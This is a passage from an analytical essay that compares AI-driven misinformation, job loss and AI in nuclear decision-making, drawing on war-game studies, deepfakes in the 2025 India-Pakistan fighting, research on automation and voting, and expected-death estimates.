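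The models in these studies differ from the ones such an officer would use. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could make it more or less cautious. Models also change quickly, and by November 2026 GPT-5.2 was several versions behind OpenAI's newest. The results are therefore a reason to test each military system before anyone relies on it, but they don't measure how it would behave.

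Another objection is that a game has no real stakes. This is a serious problem when people play, because a student who launches a simulated missile knows that nobody will die. The objection is weaker for language models, since a model advising a president in a real crisis would have nothing at stake either. Payne suggests that fear may have helped stop leaders from using nuclear weapons, and that models may not share it. But a model may respond differently to a prompt that reads like a game than to real intelligence reports, and these studies can't rule that out.

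Inconsistent advice could affect a decision even if a person makes it. Suppose a planner asks a model for advice once, and it recommends a nuclear threat. If asked again a minute later, the model might have recommended a conventional response, but the planner can't know that from one answer. The threat goes into a memo as the AI's recommendation, and automation bias may lead the memo's readers to give it too much weight. Asking the model the same question several times would reveal the inconsistency and would take little effort.

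How much risk this adds depends on what the memo would have contained without AI. Military planners already prepare nuclear options, and a threat can sometimes prevent a war. Researchers could measure the difference by giving two groups of planners the same crisis, letting only one use a model, and comparing the options each group sends to its leaders. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of whether models' tendencies change people's decisions.

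## How one harm can feed another

One harm from AI can make another more likely. A faked video could worsen a military crisis between nuclear-armed states, and people who lose work to machines may vote differently. Researchers have evidence for several steps in each of these chains, but nobody has shown AI causing either one from start to finish.

### From a fake to a nuclear crisis

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025) that a deepfake could convince a leader that an attack had begun. The leader would be under pressure to respond and might have only minutes to check. American law lets a president order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

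A fake would be most dangerous if it seemed to match something real. In one of Dumbacher's examples, an American leader watches a deepfake and then mistakes a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. Officials use satellite data to verify a warning, but they may also check foreign leaders' statements, news reports and social media. A fake could therefore look like independent confirmation of a sensor's false alarm.

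The fake could also reach the president before any official had examined it. Dumbacher points out that Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, and that leaders may trust what they see over an intelligence report. She proposes that presidents consult congressional leaders before a nuclear first strike, or that intelligence staff get a set period to validate the evidence. Both proposals are sensible because they would work even if nobody could tell that a video was fake. But her real examples of deepfakes come from the war in Ukraine, and none of them misled the leader of a nuclear-armed state.

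Leaders might also feel pressure to act on a report they know is fake if voters believe it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites experiments by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared that defying voters would hurt them politically. The experiments did not test whether a false report can create that public support. Researchers could test this by showing some people a fake report of an attack, measuring their support for retaliation, and measuring it again after a correction. No such experiment seems to have been published.

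### The fighting between India and Pakistan

On 7 May 2025, India launched missile strikes on Pakistan after a militant attack on tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed states fought for several days, and false reports spread on both sides. That night, a deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting that India had shot down two Pakistani jets. It reached prime-time television before anyone debunked it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. The next day, a deepfake showed Trump promising to "destroy Pakistan". Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) explains that both governments were making claims that outsiders could not quickly verify, which allowed false ones to spread.

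Some people spread falsehoods deliberately. Global Voices' *Guns, gags and trolls* (2025) quotes an Indian outlet that urged its more than 459,000 followers on X to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". Pakistani accounts posted invented reports of attacks on Indian military sites. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate examined 427 of the most concerning posts on X, some with almost 10 million views. Only 73 (17%) carried a warning, according to *How social media lies fuelled a rush to war*.

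The fighting is good evidence that fakes appear quickly in a crisis between nuclear-armed states and that many people see them. It is much weaker evidence about what the two governments did as a result. No public account shows that a fake changed a military decision in either country, or that officials used a sensor or a hotline to expose one. The two armies could still talk to each other, and on 10 May they used their hotline to agree to stop firing.

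Much of the false material was old footage, video game clips and invented news reports, which didn't need AI. Some of it may not have pushed towards escalation. A deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister admitting defeat could have made some Indians want more fighting, or convinced them that India had already won. Both governments claimed victory, and a public that believes it has won may accept a ceasefire more easily.

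### Where the chain has broken

False information has started several international scares that ended without a war. In most of them, officials could check something that the public couldn't.

| Date | False information | How far it got | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | A caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war | Pakistan reportedly put its air force on high alert | American officials contacted the real minister |
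| December 2016 | A fake news article claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack | Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too | Israel's defence ministry denied it |
| January 2018 | Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent out a missile alert | Residents waited 38 minutes for a correction | Military sensors showed no missile |
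| March 2022 | A deepfake showed Ukraine's president telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons | People shared it widely | He denied it in a video of his own |
| October 2022 | Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", which spreads radioactive material | Russia's defence minister raised it with several Western governments | UN inspectors visited the sites and found no sign of one |

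Sensors are a good defence against a faked launch, because a real missile produces heat and radar echoes. They are less useful against a faked threat or order, because they can't detect what a minister intends. In those cases officials need to reach the real person, which makes a cloned voice more worrying than a fake video of an explosion. In 2025 someone imitated US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to get information from officials, according to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*. The caller in 2008 managed a similar deception without AI, but he had to impersonate the minister himself, whereas AI makes this kind of deception possible for far more people.

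Checking information doesn't help if a leader already knows it is false. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises an argument by the analyst Polina Sinovets that Vladimir Putin used the dirty bomb claim to justify in advance his own possible use of a nuclear weapon. She believes deepfakes were part of that campaign. If she is right about his motive, the claim only had to convince other people.

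All five of these cases ended harmlessly, but they are too few to show how reliable the checks are. Even if checks failed independently one time in ten, there would be about a 59% chance of five successes in a row (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Most of the cases also left hours or days to investigate, while a missile fired from India could reach Pakistan in minutes.

### Automation and votes

The best evidence that automation can change politics concerns industrial robots. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) studied 3,108 American counties. They used each area's mix of industries to estimate how much its exposure to robots grew from 2011 to 2015. An area with many car factories scored high because carmakers use many robots. They then measured how much the Republican share of the vote changed between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections.

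Frey and colleagues' preferred estimate is that each additional robot per thousand workers raised Trump's vote share by 1.3 percentage points. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots would therefore have moved about 0.9 points further towards him than one at the 25th percentile. The estimate accounts for education, age, race, Chinese imports and differences between states. The researchers also based it on where industries were in 1980, to reduce the influence of recent local events. But old factory towns may have turned to Trump for other reasons that the data don't capture.

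They also calculated what would have happened with fewer new robots. If exposure had grown 10% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan. If it had grown 95% less, she would also have won Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and the presidency. This result is less secure than the link between robots and votes. A simpler estimate with the same controls gave 0.5 points per robot instead of 1.3. If the state results shrink in proportion, Clinton gains only Michigan and Trump still wins. He won each of the three states by less than 0.8 points, which means many other small influences could also have decided the election.

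County data can't show which people changed their votes. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, used surveys of individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs people of a given age, sex and education would probably have had before the robots arrived, and how easily machines could do those jobs. Looking only at people's current jobs would miss some of those harmed by automation, such as a man who now delivers food but would once have had a better job in a car factory.

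People rated as more exposed to automation tended to support the radical right more, even after the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status. The researchers regard automation as only one of many causes of this shift, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Colantone sees some reason for optimism, Bocconi University reports, because firms that adopt robots tend to be successful and so produce money that could pay for redistribution.

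*We Were the Robots* (2019), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, found no gain for left-wing parties from automation, even though these parties usually promise more redistribution. The researchers suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of compensation and that unions had become too weak to connect workers with the left. Anelli and other researchers later found that union membership fell in regions more exposed to robots, mainly because work moved to industries with fewer union members. The working paper also cites an experiment in which people chose to dismiss more immigrants when a company was replacing workers with machines than when it was restructuring for other reasons.

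### Whether AI has similar political effects

Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers without degrees, while language models affect office work, so AI may change the votes of different people than robots did. Studies so far have found conflicting patterns. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* reports that across 26 European countries, people in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right. But its survey data come mostly from before ChatGPT, so they can't show how people react to today's systems. In the United States, counties with more job adverts asking for AI skills tend to vote more Democratic, according to Brookings. Neither finding shows that AI changed anyone's vote, and the American pattern may exist mostly because technology firms cluster in Democratic cities.

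*What is Work For?* (2026) found no statistically significant link in four countries between feeling threatened by AI and voting for populist parties, either among people who work mainly for the money or among those who value the work itself. Whether people feel threatened is a more direct measure than their occupation's exposure to AI, though those who feel threatened may not yet have lost anything.

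Expecting AI to take jobs may lower people's trust in democracy even before any jobs are lost. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* combines a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries with experiments on 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. In the survey, people who thought AI would replace jobs were less satisfied with democracy. In the experiments, participants who read that AI would replace work reported less trust in democracy than those who read that it would create work, though part of the gap may come from the optimistic second message raising trust. The experiments measured attitudes soon after one message, so they don't show whether the effect lasts or changes votes.

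Politics may also shape the fear of job loss. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found that through 2025, American partisans did not clearly differ in how likely they thought AI was to displace them, but a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026. If voters increasingly take their view of AI from their party, it will be harder to interpret a link between fearing AI and voting a certain way.

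### Economic insecurity and belief in falsehoods

Job losses could also feed misinformation if economic insecurity made people more likely to believe false claims, but the evidence that it does is weak. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig cite research linking economic insecurity with lower trust in political institutions, and someone who distrusts the government may reject its corrections. But that person may also doubt conspiracy theories, so lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to more belief in false claims.

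Surveys have often found that people with low incomes are more likely to believe conspiracy theories. Those people may also differ in education, age or the news they follow, so income may not be the cause. A better study would test the same workers' ability to tell true claims from false ones before and after some of them lost their jobs, and compare those who lost their jobs with those who kept them.

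### Counting linked harms once

A moderate harm deserves a higher place in a ranking if it makes a much worse one more likely. Its full expected harm is:

direct harm + (increase in the chance of the worse harm × size of the worse harm)

Suppose that AI-made falsehoods cause 2,000 deaths a year directly, for example through bad medical advice, and also raise the yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people by 1 in 100,000. The added risk of war amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, for a total of 3,000. If the increase were 1 in 10,000, the total would be 12,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real increase. A researcher can move misinformation from the bottom of a ranking to the top by guessing a slightly larger increase.

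Researchers can also easily count the same deaths twice. Suppose that AI in warning systems adds another 2,000 expected deaths from nuclear war, so AI adds 3,000 nuclear deaths in all. A researcher can count the 1,000 that begin with a fake under misinformation or under nuclear risk. Counting them under both raises the total for the two harms from 5,000 to 6,000, although the actual number of expected deaths hasn't changed. A researcher could make the same mistake with a loss of trust in democracy by counting it once as a result of job loss and again as a result of misinformation.

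Some disasters need two causes. A fake video might lead to war only if a faulty warning system seemed to confirm it. If such wars accounted for 1,000 expected deaths a year, stopping the fakes would save 1,000 lives, and so would fixing the warning system. Both figures are correct for a government deciding whether to pay for one measure. But doing both would still save only 1,000 lives, so a ranking that adds the two figures counts every death twice.

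## Comparing the three by likelihood, severity, timing and reversibility

AI already spreads falsehoods and may already be taking jobs from young people, while no nuclear weapon is known to have gone off because of AI. But a nuclear war would be so much worse than the other two harms that even a small increase in its probability could outweigh them.

| Fear | Likelihood | Severity | Timing | Reversibility | Quality of evidence | Who can act |
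|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Certain on a small scale; unknown for a changed election result | Slight for most people; possibly great if it changes a collective decision | Now; worst just before a vote or during a crisis | Opinions mostly fade within months; their consequences may not | Good on persuasion in experiments; weak on effects outside them | AI companies, platforms, regulators |
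| Job loss | Probable for some young workers; uncertain for mass unemployment | Lower pay for years and perhaps a shorter life for each displaced worker | Possibly now, through hiring; could build up over years | Most people find other work, often at lower pay | Good on employment; disputed on the cause | Employers, national governments |
| AI in nuclear decisions | War is unlikely in any one year; AI may make it more or less likely | Millions to billions of deaths | No known case; a launch could follow a false alarm within minutes | None for the dead; doubtful for society after a large war | Weak | Nine governments and their armed forces |

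### How likely each harm is

The likelihood of misinformation and job loss depends on how much harm we require before counting either as having happened. AI tools have almost certainly misled some voters, but nobody has shown that AI changed the result of an election. AI is probably part of the reason young people are getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to it, but unemployment above 10% is still only a forecast.

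The figures for nuclear war are all forecasts. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5%, the median superforecaster at 1%, and the median respondent in a separate sample of 401 members of the public at 10%. If the risk is the same every year, these medians come to about 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. The experts disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

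*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which discusses similar forecasts about biological catastrophes, gives a reason to prefer the superforecasters. Specialists may have chosen their field because they were already pessimistic. Superforecasters who are too optimistic find this out when their other forecasts fail. But a good record of forecasting ordinary political events may not carry over to nuclear war, and experts may know of routes to war that superforecasters have missed.

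Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess the expert median. The third of experts whose guesses were least accurate gave a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the most accurate third. This gap may only show that people expect others to agree with them, so it is not necessarily a reason to distrust the highest forecasts.

Other estimates differ partly because they define the event differently. Williams and colleagues convert a 2005 survey of security experts into a 2.2% yearly chance of any nuclear attack. Experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament estimated a yearly chance of about 0.11% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on emergency food, cites two models that estimate the yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1%. This is four times the yearly rate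 implied by the median expert's 5%, even though the 5% also covers smaller wars.

None of these figures separates AI from other causes of nuclear war. AI in warning systems would matter most for what Williams and colleagues call inadvertent use, in which a state launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The median expert gave that a 1.3% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.1%. The median participant would not change their forecast of a catastrophe if missile submarines became easier to detect. This counts against the fear that using AI to find submarines would greatly increase the risk, although participants who expected an effect disagreed about its direction.

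### How bad each harm would be

Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war differ mainly in the number of deaths from famine. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, so crops would fail far from the fighting. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites Xia and colleagues, who estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who predicted less soot and a less severe outcome.

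Neither team can check its model against a real nuclear winter. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* notes that the outcome would depend on how many cities were attacked, how much smoke they produced and how much soot stayed in the atmosphere. It would also depend on how governments reacted. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, but continued trade could save many people. Even so, a war that killed 5 billion people would be 500 times as deadly as one that just met the 10 million threshold. According to the review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly.

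Losing a job harms a person far less than being killed in a war, but economists have measured the harm from job loss much better. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that displaced workers' yearly earnings fell by about 25% in the long term. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, that would add up to $300,000 over 20 years (0.25 × 60,000 × 20). The workers' losses began before they left their jobs and depended more on the local job market and their former industry than on their age or sex.

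People who lose their jobs may still earn less after they find new ones. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied workers in Washington State who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. They found that earnings stayed low mainly because hourly pay had dropped and was slow to recover. These workers could therefore no longer be counted as unemployed while still earning much less than before.

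Job loss can also shorten lives. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched employment records from Pennsylvania with death records. Men displaced from long-held jobs had death rates 50% to 100% higher than expected in the following year, and still 10% to 15% higher 20 years later. If an increase of that size lasted for the rest of his life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

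Poor health can also cause job loss, which makes such studies hard to interpret. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* reduces the problem by looking at sudden closures of Dutch firms, where the employer didn't choose whom to dismiss. Losing a job in this way raised older men's chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points.

Both studies of mortality cover men who already had careers. They don't show what happens to graduates who can't find a first job, though there is more evidence of AI harming young people than any other group. Long-serving office workers may also cope differently from Pennsylvania's factory workers in the 1980s.

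### How fast the harms arrive and whether people can undo them

Governments can use payroll records and chatbot audits to detect growing job losses or misinformation while there is still time to respond, but a president might have only minutes to judge a missile warning. Misinformation can also leave too little time to respond if a convincing fake appears the night before a vote or during a military crisis.

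Most of the opinion change caused by a chatbot fades within months. If voters elect a government because of a falsehood, they can later replace it, but they can't always reverse what it did. No one knows how long it takes to rebuild trust in news or elections.

Governments can replace at least part of a displaced worker's lost wages, but they can't restore lost years of life. How far a society could recover from a nuclear war would depend on the war's size. The rest of the world might keep its farms, factories and governments after a war that killed ten million people, but might not after one that killed billions.

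### How good the evidence is and who can act on it

Of the three, jobs have the best evidence because employers and governments keep records on millions of workers. Economists can see whether employment has fallen, even when they disagree about the cause. Researchers have also run large randomised experiments on persuasion, but they know much less about what AI does to beliefs outside a paid study.

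The evidence on AI in nuclear decisions is much weaker. It comes mainly from false alarms that predate modern AI, experiments that did not involve serving warning officers, and simulated crises. This evidence is too weak to justify a confident estimate that the risk is high or low.

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, so a few leaders could reduce the risk quickly if they agreed, but they rarely do. Participants in the study by Williams and colleagues thought the most effective of six general policies would be a secure network that let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis. The median expert expected it to cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. They put the chance that states would build it at only 15% and 10%, respectively. Such a network could also help a leader check whether a threatening video was fake.

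Armed forces also need a way to test the AI they buy. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners, who agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity for such testing. According to its foreword, AI is entering nuclear warning and decision support even though policy keeps it out of launch decisions.

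Responsibility for the other two harms is more divided. Employers can keep training beginners, and governments can support people who lose their jobs. AI companies can make their assistants more accurate, but they can't control an open-weight model running on a propagandist's computer.

### Expected deaths and years of life

Multiplying probabilities by deaths shows how much depends on AI's effect on the chance of war. Assume that the war would kill 100 million people. If AI adds 0.1 percentage points to its probability each year, the added risk is 100,000 expected deaths a year:

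0.001 × 100,000,000 = 100,000

If AI adds only 0.001 percentage points to the yearly chance of nuclear war, it causes 1,000 deaths a year on average. If it lowers the chance by the same amount, for example by preventing false alarms, it saves 1,000 lives a year on average.

AI could on balance reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable in which experts considered how AI tools could reduce nuclear risk. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that AI could help government staff explore how a crisis might unfold by examining millions of scenarios instead of a handful. That could reveal ways to end a crisis, but also attractive ways to attack.

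The high figure of 0.1 points looks doubtful because it would be two-fifths of the total yearly risk implied by the median expert's forecast, and twice the risk implied by the median superforecaster's. Williams and colleagues also asked both groups how much a policy they call "AI risk assessment" would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 2045. The median answers were 0.5 percentage points for experts and 0.04 for superforecasters, or about 0.024 and 0.002 points a year. These are only rough guides to AI's added risk, because the policy might remove just part of that risk and the forecasts were about wars that kill more than 10 million people, not 100 million.

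The table below compares this risk with job loss by converting both to years of life lost. It assumes that each person killed in the war loses 40 years and that each displaced worker loses 1.25 years, the middle of Sullivan and von Wachter's range. Displaced workers here are those who would have kept their jobs if not for AI.

| Assumption | Expected years of life lost per year |
|---|---|
| AI adds 0.1 points to the yearly chance of war | 4,000,000 |
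| AI displaces 1 million workers a year | 1,250,000 |
| AI adds 0.024 points (based on the median expert) | 960,000 |
| AI displaces 100,000 workers a year | 125,000 |
| AI adds 0.002 points (based on the median superforecaster) | 80,000 |
| AI adds 0.001 points | 40,000 |
| AI removes 0.001 points | −40,000 |

Whether job loss or nuclear war takes more years of life depends on whose forecast one uses and how many workers are displaced. If 100,000 workers are displaced, job loss takes more years than nuclear war under the superforecasters' figure, but far fewer under the experts' figure. If a million are displaced, job loss takes more under both. Either number is conceivable. American employers alone blamed AI for more than 140,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, though AI did not necessarily cause them all.

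The estimate of 1.25 years per worker may be much too high. If each extra death in the Dutch study took away 20 years of life, the average loss would be 0.12 years per displaced man (0.006 × 20). For 100,000 workers, that comes to 12,000 years, less than the loss from the smallest increase in the chance of war shown in the table. But this lower figure counts only deaths in the first five years.

The war's death toll matters just as much. Every war figure in the table would be 50 times as large if the war killed 5 billion people, and a tenth as large if it killed 10 million.

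Measuring harm in years of life also leaves out most of what displaced workers lose. If 100,000 people each lost $300,000 in earnings, the total would be $30 billion. But the AI that displaced them might also make goods cheaper or create work for others. Ignoring those gains would overstate the net harm to society, though they may not go to the people who lost their jobs.

### Why misinformation has no comparable figure

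Researchers can measure some of the harm that falsehoods do, such as money lost to fraud. The median forecast among the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many forecasters cited deepfakes and personalised messages as reasons for their forecasts. The $24 billion difference is an estimate of the losses faster progress would add, but it includes crimes that don't involve deception.

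Most other harms from misinformation are small and affect many people. A false story might make a voter dislike a senator slightly more or waste an hour of a journalist's time. To add these harms up, researchers would need to know how many people believed each falsehood and how much it harmed them. Many false beliefs do the believer no harm, but a false belief about medicine can be fatal.

The largest harm from misinformation may come from bad collective decisions. Suppose a town votes on whether to build a flood barrier. Falsehoods turn 2% of voters against it, and it loses by one percentage point. Ten years later, a flood kills 50 people whom the barrier would have saved. The falsehoods led to those deaths. If the barrier had lost by ten points, the same falsehoods would have led to none, even though they deceived as many people. Measuring the harm therefore requires knowing how close the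 vote was and what would have happened after the opposite result.

It also requires a judgement about which result was worse. That judgement is easy for a flood barrier that would have saved lives, but voters disagree about taxes and immigration for reasons unrelated to false beliefs. A researcher who counts one party's victory as a harm has taken a side. Counting false beliefs avoids this problem, but there is no neutral way to convert a false belief into years of life.

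Forecasts about democracy don't isolate the harm from misinformation either. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, up from two now. That would be an enormous harm, but forecasters who expected it pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression, and misinformation's share of the risk is unknown. Falsehoods could also make a nuclear crisis worse, so the figures for war may already include part of their harm.

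Misinformation therefore has no row in the table of life-years. Leaving it out is better than inventing a number, but its absence is not an estimate of zero.

### Which harms should come first

Some people want governments to deal first with harms that AI already causes. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models replied that regulators should concentrate on what the companies building AI are doing now. The best argument for this view is that present harms have identifiable victims and testable remedies. If wage insurance fails to help displaced workers, officials can see that in earnings records and change the program. They would get no such feedback on a policy to prevent nuclear war, because years of peace would be weak evidence that it had worked.

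People who hold this view can mistake what is easy to measure for what matters most. A government that waits for victims before it acts can't prevent a harm that is disastrous even if it happens only once. Nuclear safeguards, for example, have to be in place before a false alarm occurs.

Others put catastrophe first because of its size. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Multiplying the difference of four percentage points by 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, gives 32 million expected deaths, or more than a million a year. That would exceed any plausible number of deaths from job loss. But the forecasts cover every way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so they are not estimates of the risk from AI in nuclear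 decisions.

Most security practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI at or above the level they personally found acceptable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that danger, supported the survey.

Critics reply that tiny probabilities of vast harm can justify anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point could be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives, because so many people might live in the future. By that reasoning, almost any spending to prevent extinction would be worth more than almost any spending to help the unemployed. Bostrom described this problem in the story "Pascal's Mugging", in which a robber with no weapon persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.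 However unlikely Pascal thinks he is to get the reward, the robber can make up for it by promising a larger one.

This objection is weak against the case for preventing nuclear war in general. Even at the superforecasters' rate of about 0.05% a year, the chance of a catastrophe over 50 years would be about 2.5%, and it would kill people alive today. The objection is stronger against claims about AI's share of the risk. If someone raises their estimate of that share from 0.001 percentage points a year to 0.01, the expected deaths rise tenfold, but no existing data could show which estimate is right, so the choice reflects little more than how worried that person is.

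A third group denies that present harms and catastrophes compete. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make readers less worried about immediate harms. Some measures also help with both. Independent testing can catch a chatbot that misinforms voters as well as a military system that misreads sensor data, and a government might use some of the same experts for both. Many other measures use separate budgets, since different officials run early-warning systems and unemployment insurance.

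The claim that the harms don't compete is more convincing for public concern than for legislation and research, where choosing one project often means postponing another. A legislature that spends a month on one AI bill has a month less for another, and researchers' time is limited in the same way. Competition can occur even within one fear. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are so fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons that they neglect more realistic threats.
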